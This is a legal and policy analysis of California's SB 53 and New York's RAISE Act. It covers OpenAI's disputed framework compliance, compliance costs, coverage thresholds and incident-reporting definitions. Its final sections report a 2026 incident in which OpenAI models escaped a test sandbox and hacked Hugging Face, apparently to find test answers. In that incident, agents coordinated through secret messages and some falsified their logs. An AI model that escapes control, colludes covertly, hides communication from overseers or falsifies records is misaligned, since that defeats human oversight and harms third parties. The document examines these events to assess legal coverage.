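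That line contains no condition about autonomy, but the risk column does. OpenAI wrote there that a model able to bypass technical controls could undermine the company's handling of every other risk "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy means the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI argues that this condition also limits the safeguard, while the Midas Project argues that a High rating alone was enough to require it.

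Parts of the framework support OpenAI. The heading of the safeguards column calls its contents "guidelines", and according to the framework, OpenAI chooses safeguards by working out how a risk could materialise in a given deployment. If a misaligned model can do serious damage only when it can also act alone for long periods, a model without that ability arguably does not need the safeguard.

The rest of the text weighs against OpenAI's reading that the duty applies only to models with long-range autonomy. In the same cell of the table, one safeguard applies "for external deployment" and another "for large-scale internal deployment", so OpenAI evidently knew how to limit a safeguard when it wanted to. The appendix on misaligned models is even harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. It lists several arguments the company can use to show that its safeguards suffice, and one is that the model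 lacks autonomous capability. If the duty applied only to models with long-range autonomy, OpenAI could never make that argument about a model subject to it.

Another passage requires a "misalignment" safeguards report for any model with High capability in a tracked category, and cybersecurity is one of those categories. But OpenAI placed this passage in the entry for long-range autonomy, so both sides can cite it. On balance the wording favours the Midas Project, though a court might not agree.

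Under the appendix, OpenAI could also have satisfied the duty, even on its accuser's reading, by documenting that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act alone for long periods. The framework suggests evaluations of long-range autonomy as evidence of this, but OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust ones. It had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests work in a computer's command line.

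The system card contains evidence on both sides of that factual question. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage cyber operations. But OpenAI described results from the simulated attacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

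### OpenAI's answer and the state's response

OpenAI addressed the problem in the system card, before the accusation became news. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any model with High cybersecurity capability needed the safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when that capability was combined with long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this clearer in future versions. After the accusation, a spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The spokesperson said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in the substitute tests and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

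Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI could have updated its plan before the release. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: a company chooses its own plan, may change it as needed, and must only avoid breaking it or lying about it. OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute by adding a few words to the safeguards column before it released the model, though it would have had to publish a justification if the change was material.

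A separate legal question is whether the system card's clarification itself materially changed the framework. If the clarification only explained what the framework had always meant, the Act required nothing more of OpenAI. If it removed safeguards that the framework had required, OpenAI had to publish the revised framework and its reasons for the change.

A case against OpenAI would also have to prove the second item on the list. OpenAI did not publish its Frontier Governance Framework, which it designates as its framework under SB 53, until 28 May 2026. In February, the Midas Project treated the older Preparedness Framework as binding, and OpenAI's reported reply disputed what that document meant but not its legal status. Unless OpenAI had designated another document by then, either the Preparedness Framework was its framework under the Act or OpenAI had published none, which would itself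 be a violation.

The false-statement claim looks weaker than the claim about conduct. The system card's introduction described OpenAI as "activating the associated safeguards", which could suggest that all of them were in place. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's own tracking, contrasts this phrase with OpenAI's admission much later in the card that its monitoring of internal use worked only after the fact and would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. Because OpenAI published this weakness in the same document, it is in a good position to argue that it misled nobody. The spokesperson's claim of compliance also falls under the ban if it is false, but OpenAI could defend it as a reasonable reading held in good faith.

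The claim that OpenAI broke its framework would depend on how a court reads an unclear promise. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which would hurt OpenAI. But a safety framework isn't a contract, and courts can be reluctant to punish a defendant for breaking an unclear rule. The Act calls for a liberal interpretation that serves its purposes, but that instruction applies to the statute, not to the documents companies write under it. On the same facts, a judge could find a violation by following the plain wording of the safeguards column, or full compliance by accepting the company's account of what it meant.

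The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Nolan returned to the dispute in July but mentioned no resulting investigation, penalty or finding.

### The same framework after the July incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Safety experts then asked whether OpenAI had reached "Critical", the higher danger level in its Preparedness Framework (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*). OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

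One of the two definitions of Critical cybersecurity capability requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought a plain reading covered the incident, but acknowledged that the flaws the models used might not have been severe enough. The other definition has no severity test, but it requires a model to carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the classification, but referred to a review it was conducting with outside advisers.

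The incident also weakened the defence that OpenAI had used in February. The models reportedly operated on their own for days, and OpenAI was already treating one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity. Johnston argued that the safeguards rule therefore applied even on the company's own reading. But the legal position had changed since February. Nolan, a reporter, described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in February but called the Preparedness Framework voluntary in July. The new compliance document from May probably explains the difference, since California now has to judge OpenAI mainly by that text.

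OpenAI did eventually pause its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, in August while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). This is close to what the voluntary promise called for, which suggests that such a promise can influence a company even without a penalty for breaking it. However, an alarming public incident had also given OpenAI strong reasons to pause.

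### Whether companies will promise less

One objection to the enforceable-promise view is that companies will promise less if they can be punished for breaking their promises. This objection applies especially to SB 53, which lets each company choose what its plan contains. Because breaches of precise promises are easier to prove, a company can reduce its legal risk by making fewer and vaguer promises.

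Gallagher reports that xAI's framework of August 2025 said the company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. The company said the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Had SB 53 been in force, the attorney general could have compared the test result with the limit in the framework, and xAI would have had to find its exception in the text. OpenAI's unclear table gives the state a much harder case, so a lawyer who compared the two would see an advantage in unclear drafting.

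The ban on false statements could have a similar effect, by giving companies a reason to say less about catastrophic risk. Readers of *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, debated this point in the comments. One observed that companies already had reasons to avoid the subject, and another replied that those reasons can always become stronger. A third said the ban does more good than harm if the Act also forces companies to discuss the risks in enough detail. SB 53 requires companies to cover ten subjects in their frameworks and include risk summaries in their transparency reports, but it doesn't specify how detailed either must be.

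The companies' compliance documents support the objection. Gallagher points out that Anthropic's document defines risk tiers but attaches no binding mitigations to them. OpenAI's two documents can be compared more closely because the newer one copies parts of the older one.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (designated under SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
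| Highest cybersecurity level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Almost the same definition of the level, but no promise to halt development |
| Misaligned models inside the company | Safeguards for large-scale internal use of models with High cybersecurity capability | "Appropriate" mitigations; most tiers for loss of control "remain exploratory" |
| Release | No release of a High model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | No release if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |
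| Outside evaluators | OpenAI "will work with" them where testing is warranted and feasible | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain" outside input |

The binding document covers smaller disasters than the voluntary one, as the Act's definition of catastrophic risk requires, and it contains a real commitment on release. But it lacks the two promises that caused trouble for OpenAI in 2026, to have safeguards for internal use and to halt at the highest level. OpenAI writes in the newer document that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices, and refers readers to the older one for how it decides on releases. The attorney general might argue that this makes parts of the older document binding too. OpenAI would presumably answer that it had named only one document as its framework under the Act.

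The law still applies in part when a company moves a promise into a voluntary policy, because it bans any false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI said it was following the Preparedness Framework when it knew it wasn't, the attorney general could sue over that statement. Breaking a voluntary promise would alone be harder to punish, since a sincere promise isn't false when the company makes it.

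### Law or competition

Companies have also weakened promises that SB 53 never made binding. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Two of the companies' earlier decisions suggest that competition better explains this trend.

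OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53, when no state could yet enforce the document. It had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable protections, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework allows this response to a rival only if OpenAI judges that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces it publicly, and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

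Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, after SB 53 had taken effect, but the decision concerned a policy that the company had not designated under the Act. People at Anthropic gave commercial reasons for the change. Gallagher quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, as saying that it could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think that this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

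SB 53's penalties are also small for large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, while Gallagher puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion. Delaying an important model by even a few weeks could cost the company far more than the fine. The risk of litigation and bad publicity probably matters more to OpenAI than the penalty, but it is still hard to believe that SB 53 alone persuaded four large developers to give up their promises to pause.

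The law does seem to explain why Anthropic and OpenAI now keep two documents, because each company wrote the second expressly to meet legal requirements. Competition thus accounts for much of the weakening of voluntary promises, while the Act explains why the binding ones are cautious. The two pressures can also combine. Karnofsky was describing how a strict self-imposed rule tempts a company to find that its model falls short of the threshold, and a legal penalty would add to that temptation. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI's judgement that the model lacked long-range autonomy also spared the company the extra safeguards. The judgement may have been sincere, but OpenAI was assessing its own product with tests that it admitted were inadequate.

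### How lawyers advise companies to draft

Law firms' public alerts contain little advice on how firmly to word a framework. Kumayama and colleagues advise developers to check whether the Act covers them, start drafting a compliant framework, set up incident-reporting procedures, and revise employment policies. They also warn in a footnote that publishing a framework may expose a company to liability under general statutes such as California's False Advertising Law. Morrison Foerster and O'Melveny mostly set out the duties and penalties. None of the three recommends vague language, though a firm that did so privately would be unlikely to publish it. But their warnings give lawyers a reason to use it. If every commitment can support a penalty action, and perhaps a consumer claim, a cautious lawyer will qualify any commitment that the client might not keep.

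A lawyer could also conclude from the OpenAI dispute that clearer drafting, and not only vaguer drafting, can protect a company. The company can put each condition next to the safeguard it limits, define the capability that triggers the safeguard, and promise only tests that it knows how to run. If OpenAI had written "for models that also have long-range autonomy" in the safeguards column, the Midas Project would have had a much weaker case, and the public would have known in advance which models the promise covered. Clear limits are better for outsiders than a rule that looks strict but has an unwritten exception.

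The Act puts some limit on how little a framework can contain, since a company faces a penalty if it fails to publish "a compliant document". The attorney general could argue that a few empty sentences do not describe how a company approaches a subject. But this argument would work only in extreme cases, because the Act sets no minimum standard for the safeguards themselves.

Gallagher thinks someone outside the companies should set such a standard, and compares the present system to letting public companies write the accounting rules for their own audits. In American accounting, an independent expert board writes the rules, supervised by a federal regulator. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, has argued that the Act's lack of prescriptive rules is a strength because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define best practice. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't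 write the technical rules, so they disagree mainly about whether anyone else outside the companies is ready to write them.

Until someone does, California will probably find procedural promises the easiest to enforce. OpenAI's compliance framework commits the company to running a set of evaluations before it deploys a covered model and documenting why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The attorney general could check both against the company's records. To prove that a mitigation was not "appropriate", the state would have to persuade a court to overrule the company's technical judgement, probably after a long argument between expert witnesses.

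## The view that paperwork and cost are the main change

Some critics think the laws' main effect is to make companies produce documents. A promise to run a test and document the result is easy to enforce, but it is largely a promise to do paperwork. Supporters of SB 53 concede much of the basis for this view. In a letter reproduced by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), the Secure AI Project and other backers called the bill's requirements for large companies "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". If a company already tests its models and publishes the results, a law requiring this mainly adds legal review, deadlines, filings and records.

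*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, distinguishes a regulation's administrative costs, such as paperwork, from its substantive costs, such as redesigning a product to meet a standard. SB 1047 would have imposed both. SB 53 imposes administrative costs on every developer it covers, and substantive costs mostly where a company has committed to something expensive in its own framework.

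Critics of New York's original RAISE bill doubted that such work would make models safer. Will Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) that the bill put compliance ahead of safety outcomes. He asked why a developer whose safety protocols worked should have to keep test records for five years. *New York's RAISE Act: A Critical Assessment*, published by the law firm BurgherGray in January 2026, argued that the result would be "compliance theater," with developers carefully documenting tests that might predict little, because a controlled test cannot reproduce what happens when millions of people use a model.

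The objection about the value of testing also applies to the final laws, which require summaries of risk assessments but set no standard for them. The objection about records mostly no longer applies, because SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act impose the five-year rule only on information that a company redacts from its published documents. The state needs the originals to tell whether a redaction was justified.

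### Deciding whether the law applies

Law firms' task lists usually start with checking whether a company meets the legal thresholds. Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53*, the most detailed of these guides, tells companies to list every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified, estimate the computing power used for each, and add up the corporate group's revenue. OpenAI and Google have little need for a lawyer to do this, but a company close to the thresholds might need one.

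Suppose a company belongs to a group that had $600 million in revenue in the last calendar year. The company takes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and trains it with another 2 × 10^25 operations.

9 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 = 11 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

Neither run reaches 10^26 alone, but together they exceed it by 10 percent. Orrick and Nelson Mullins both explain that the Act adds later training to the original run. If the company did both runs itself, it is therefore a frontier developer, and its group's revenue makes it a large one, with the full set of duties. It could qualify as soon as it starts the second run, because the definition includes a developer who "intends to use" enough computing power.

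The answer is much less clear if an unrelated company did the original run. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the definition of a frontier model includes computing power from "the original training run" but does not specify who must have carried it out. A frontier developer, however, is defined by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and this company has used only 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. It could argue that the Act does not cover it. The attorney general could reply that the second definition refers back to the first, so the original run counts for whoever takes the total past the threshold.

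Both readings have awkward results. On the company's reading, the model is above the threshold but has no frontier developer, because neither company passed the threshold alone (one used 9 × 10^25 operations and the other 2 × 10^25). On the attorney general's reading, a bank that slightly fine-tuned somebody else's frontier model would become a frontier developer. The company's reading seems better because it gives effect to the words "the person has used", and because the Legislature said in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. No court has settled the point, and a cautious company might prepare to be covered anyway.

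The Act is also unclear when a sister company did the original run. It combines affiliates' revenues but does not specify whether to combine their computing power.

Whether the Act covers a model can also depend on how its computing power is measured. If the original run actually took 8 × 10^25 operations, the total would be exactly 10^26, and the model would not be covered because the Act applies only above that figure. The definitions have no rule for abandoned runs or for computing power used to generate training data. A company that starts from another developer's model may also have to rely on that developer's estimate.

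Revenue can also be uncertain. If $150 million of the group's $600 million came from a joint venture it did not control, the remaining $450 million would fall below the threshold, and the company would have only the lighter duties. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that affiliates may include major investors. But the Act's test is control, so a large minority stake alone does not seem to be enough to make an investor an affiliate.

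California's Legislature evidently expected some of these problems. When the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training if the Act will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. New York's law uses the same wording, and the Financial Services office there could clarify it without new legislation.

### The work inside a covered company

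The framework is probably the largest single task. Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, warns in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that a company cannot "just mash something together" a week before the deadline. Nelson Mullins recommends a working group from the legal, research and security teams to compare existing practice with the statute and keep a version-controlled document. SB 53 does not require a company to name one person as the framework's owner, though somebody has to make sure staff follow it. New York comes closer to requiring this, since a disclosure statement under New York State Senate's *S. 8828* must name two substitutes and a main contact, who must answer the state's inquiries.

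The transparency report makes legal review part of every launch. Nelson Mullins advises companies to prepare templates, add the report to the release checklist and write down what counts as a substantial modification. Because of the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, the firm also recommends reviewing press releases, blog posts and investor materials, and keeping a record that links each public claim to the internal document supporting it. This work involves staff who may never have read the framework.

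Redactions need a separate review. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* advises companies to remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details before publishing. Marian Waldmann Agarwal of Morrison Foerster expects companies to redact frameworks more heavily than transparency reports. Companies must also write the justification the Act requires for each redaction.

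Companies need a way to identify safety incidents quickly. Davis Wright Tremaine says they must have internal procedures for distinguishing a technical bug from a critical safety incident. Vivek Mohan of Gibson Dunn told Cybersecurity Law Report that setting up a way to escalate incidents to senior managers should be a "day one" task. Nelson Mullins suggests logging the date and time of discovery, since the deadline depends on it. New York's 72 hours can start before a company has reached a conclusion, once it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. Agarwal thinks the deadline may be hard to meet because the first days after a failure are usually chaotic. The engineers who can explain the failure will also be working to stop it.

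The employment rules fit the paperwork view least well, because they change what an employee can safely do as well as adding administration. Because of the whistleblower protections, Kumayama and colleagues advise companies to review their non-disclosure agreements, employment contracts and personnel policies. A large developer must also give monthly updates to any employee who uses its anonymous reporting channel. Steptoe adds that directors and officers must receive the disclosures and the company's responses at least quarterly.

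### What the work costs

There appears to be no measured figure for what SB 53 has cost any company. The closest official figures are estimates of the state's own costs. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that the Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that on eight staff and outside consultants. The estimate was for the July 2025 version of the bill, which still included audits and directed incident reports to the attorney general. The later Senate analysis repeated the estimate, although amendments had by then removed the audits and redirected the reports to Cal OES. Neither analysis estimated developers' costs.

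Governor Hochul's memorandum on the RAISE Act is also weak evidence about cost. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, thought business concerns had strongly influenced the changes she negotiated. In the passages that they and Davis Wright Tremaine quote, she objected to "broad compliance obligations" but gave no figure for their cost.

Rinehart's June 2025 estimate is the most relevant for companies. He had several leading chatbots read the original RAISE bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart described the first-year work as roughly one full-time job.

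Rinehart had earlier applied the method to a rule proposed by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). The rule would have required developers of advanced models to report every quarter. The bureau estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year in total for up to 15 companies, which Rinehart calculated as 333 hours per company. If the rule had covered only five to eight companies, the range that Brookings gives for SB 53, the same total would have meant 625 to 1,000 hours each. Industry groups called the official figure far too low. Peko Wan, who runs a cryptocurrency payments company, put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

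The table compares these estimates with revenue of $500 million, the minimum for a large frontier developer. It converts hours to dollars at $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers that California used to estimate the cost of its privacy rules.

| Estimate | Law | Method | Per company | Share of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rinehart, first year | Original RAISE bill | Chatbots read the bill | 1,070–2,810 hours | 0.02–0.06% |
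| Rinehart, later years | Original RAISE bill | Chatbots read the bill | 280–1,600 hours a year | 0.01–0.03% |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Proposed federal reporting rule | Agency estimate, divided by 15 | 333 hours a year | 0.01% |
| Rinehart, first year | Proposed federal reporting rule | Chatbots played compliance officers | 280–1,140 hours | 0.01–0.02% |
| Wan | Proposed federal reporting rule | One executive's estimate | $570,000–$815,500 a year | 0.11–0.16% |

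Outside law firms charge much more than a lawyer's wage. At an assumed rate of $1,500 an hour, Rinehart's highest estimate would come to $4.2 million, or 0.8 percent of $500 million. That is noticeable for the smallest company that counts as a large developer but trivial for Google.

None of these numbers is very reliable. For the federal rule, Claude estimated about four times as many hours as ChatGPT. Rinehart took the spread in the chatbots' answers on the RAISE bill as a sign that the law was unpredictable, but the spread may just as well reflect a weak method. He had acknowledged in the earlier article that such figures are not definitive. Official estimates can be poor too, and he cites a 2018 federal review of 200 of them that found one as much as $270 million too low and another more than 12 million hours too high.

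The RAISE estimate also covers duties that New York later dropped. The original bill required an annual independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), but the final law does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. That should lower the cost in New York, though Illinois will require audits from 2028. Still, one full-time job seems low for work that involves lawyers, researchers and security staff at every major release. The true cost could easily be several times higher and still be small compared with a large developer's revenue.

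New York will also charge large developers for the cost of running its scheme. The law sets neither the total nor a method for dividing it. California's Department of Justice expected its own work to cost $2 million a year. If New York's office cost the same and eight companies split the bill equally, each would pay $250,000 a year. Failing to file the disclosure statement can also cost $1,000 a day.

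There is no comparable figure for Europe. The European Commission assessed costs when it proposed the AI Act in 2021, but legislators added the duties for general-purpose models later. Several larger American figures concern other laws, so it would be a mistake to quote them as the cost of frontier transparency. The $55 billion that *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites was California's estimate for its consumer privacy act, which applies to tens of thousands of businesses. The economic analysis that Crenshaw describes for the US Chamber of Commerce starts from Colorado's broader AI law. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) examines a bill on automated decisions.

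The argument about cost is therefore weak for large developers. It is stronger if it includes lost time, which none of the estimates cover. Delaying an important launch by a week, or diverting senior researchers to paperwork, could cost far more than the lawyers' hours. But the laws do not impose a waiting period, and a company can publish its transparency report on the day of release, so any delay would come mostly from the company's own review process.

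Costs may also fall as AI does more of the work. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* expects AI systems to run evaluations, compile transparency reports, watch for incidents and file disclosures. Frontier developers are well placed to benefit because they build these systems. Automation would weaken the complaint about cost but not the complaint about paperwork, because automating a report does not make it more informative.

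### Companies below the thresholds

Opponents often argue that the burden falls on small companies. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups, says in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that state bills like those proposed in California and New York raise costs even for small developers. There is little support for this claim in SB 53, which imposes no duties on developers below the computing threshold and only the lighter duties on those above it but below the revenue threshold.

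Companies that only buy AI are more likely to notice the laws' effects in their contracts. Bradford Newman of Eversheds Sutherland told Cybersecurity Law Report that customers and developers would look more closely at warranties about a model's safety and legal compliance, and at who pays if something goes wrong. He also expects disputes over insurance. In *California's SB 53*, Glassman advises businesses that use frontier AI to review their contracts and their rights to audit suppliers.

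A bank choosing a model might, for instance, use a questionnaire to ask the developer whether the published framework covers the exact version on offer, whether the intended uses in the transparency report include banking, and how soon the developer would warn customers of a critical safety incident. The last question matters because incident reports to the state are confidential and the Act gives customers no right to see them. A customer that wants such warnings has to negotiate for them, and a small customer will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms.

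The laws could also save customers some work. Buyers can now read a large developer's framework and risk summaries for free, whereas before they might have had to request similar information. These effects on contracts are still predictions, and Newman and Glassman cite no contract that has changed because of the laws.

Investors and buyers have their own reasons to check a developer's computing records. If a large corporation acquires a small laboratory that has trained a frontier model, the laboratory may need a framework that it did not have to write as an independent company. Due diligence on such a deal should therefore cover past training runs and public statements about catastrophic risk.

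Some smaller developers will reach the thresholds by growing. Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, though one developer may account for many of these models. But the computing threshold is fixed while computing gets cheaper. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* estimates that reaching 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023 and projects that the cost will keep falling. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no cost test to exclude cheaper models, and it does not adjust its revenue threshold for inflation.

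A start-up that expects to cross the computing threshold would be wise to record its training runs now, because they could be hard to reconstruct later. It has less reason to write a full framework years before its revenue approaches $500 million.

### How law firms describe the duties

Much of the evidence about compliance work comes from law firms that sell that work. Skadden notes that state laws treat its memorandum as advertising, and the guides from Nelson Mullins and Baker Botts are labeled "Attorney Advertising". These labels are routine and do not make the advice wrong, but a law firm gains potential clients when more companies believe that a law applies to them, so readers have reason to compare the guides with the statute.

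Several assessments describe the Act too broadly. Glassman says it covers large companies that train, fine-tune or deploy a frontier model, and National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) addresses companies that "develop or deploy" one. Under the Act, only training a frontier model makes a company a frontier developer. Baker Botts includes contractors in the whistleblower protections, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says an amendment had removed contractors. Steptoe recommends a framework for all of a company's public-facing AI models, while the Act requires one only for frontier models.

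Nelson Mullins widens the duties more subtly, by treating topics that developers must address as actions they must take. For example, it tells developers to use third-party evaluators, but the Act only requires them to describe their approach to using such evaluators, so a company could say that it rarely uses them. The risk registers, submission templates and incident logs in its guide are sensible ways to comply, but the Act does not require them. Glassman's governance dashboards are also optional.

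National Law Review also predicts that the Act's definitions "will likely expand". They might, but the Department of Technology must recommend definitions that keep the law focused on the frontier of AI development. As computing gets cheaper, that could mean a higher threshold and fewer covered companies.

Glassman says that the Act specifies no penalty per violation, but it sets a maximum of $1 million. Nelson Mullins says that the Act does not explicitly require an annual review of the framework, but it does. Both errors make the law look less demanding than it is, which suggests haste more than commercial interest. Other firms stress how few companies the laws reach, as in the title of Ilan, Dunning and colleagues (2025), *California Enacts Landmark AI Safety Law But With Very Narrow Applicability*. Davis Wright Tremaine says that companies that only use, license, host or build on other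 developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's law. Most businesses should therefore need only a short threshold analysis, though Nelson Mullins suggests that some companies outside both thresholds may want to explore "voluntary alignment".

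## Which incidents companies have to report

Law firms advise developers to log a safety incident as soon as someone notices it, but developers can follow this advice only if they know what counts as one. SB 53's definition is narrow, and most of it applies only after someone has died or been injured. California officials treated the best-known AI incident of the Act's first year as outside the definition. Their reading is defensible, but weaker than they made it sound.

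### The four kinds of critical safety incident

In the text that AGORA reproduces, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury as a result;
2. harm resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
3. a loss of control over a frontier model that kills or physically injures somebody;
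4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The clause on model weights leaves out most thefts. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of OpenAI's best model, SB 53 would not require OpenAI to tell Cal OES until the theft led to a death or injury. By then it might be hard to connect the harm to the theft.

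On the natural reading of the clause on catastrophic risk, the risk materialises only when an incident causes harm on the statutory scale, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The Act favours this reading because it defines the risk by its outcome, and companies deciding whether to report will presumably adopt it. One could also argue that the risk materialises as soon as a model carries out the dangerous act, such as an unsupervised cyberattack, and that any resulting harm then counts, because the clause refers to "harm" and not to catastrophic harm.

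Companies have to report a loss of control after much less damage, since a single bodily injury is enough. But the Act doesn't define "loss of control", so a company and the state could disagree about whether the term covers a model that pursued its assigned goal by forbidden means.

Only the deception clause requires no harm, partly because of late bargaining. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the amendments made to address opponents' concerns, including one that limited certain categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm". Another change made the bill stricter for companies. In July the threshold for catastrophic risk was more than 100 deaths, according to an earlier analysis by the committee, and the final Act lowered it to more than 50.

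A reader of a press release from Senator Wiener's office on the California Senate website would have expected companies to report far more than the final text requires. The release's examples of reportable incidents included "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control", with no mention of death or injury.

### Deadlines and what a report contains

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES, but only 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority of an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The 24-hour deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, so it covers fewer emergencies than it seems to. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control in a hospital's network and could switch off equipment that keeps patients alive. The clause on loss of control doesn't apply until a patient is injured. Before then, the Act requires neither a warning within 24 hours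 nor a report within 15 days, unless the model has also deceived its developer. Most companies would presumably call the hospital anyway, and other laws might require them to.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law protects employees who report company activities they believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, but does not require the company to report the same danger to Cal OES.

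The report can be very short. Cal OES's form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but doesn't have to. Cal OES must review developers' reports, and it may pass reports on to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering trade secrets and security. Because the reports are confidential, the public would not have learned anything from a report on the July incident.

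Members of the public can use the same reporting system, so a company attacked by an AI model could file its own report. Cal OES may review such reports but is not required to.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models were supposed to stay in a closed environment, but some got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, apparently looking for the test answers. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked it to the test. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released.

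An independent investigation by METR, published in late August, made the incident look worse. Pho (2026) summarised its findings in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. About 1,200 agents, meaning copies of the models working on their own, found a message board where they could leave one another secret messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Some agents also falsified parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had agreed to give outside researchers access to only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May.

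Three of the four clauses are easy to apply. Nobody appears to have died or been injured, which rules out the clauses on model weights and loss of control. The incident resembled two of the kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But nobody has suggested that it caused close to $1 billion in damage. At a legislative hearing in August, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that data had been taken on a broad scale from Hugging Face's customers.

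### Whether the agents' deception was reportable

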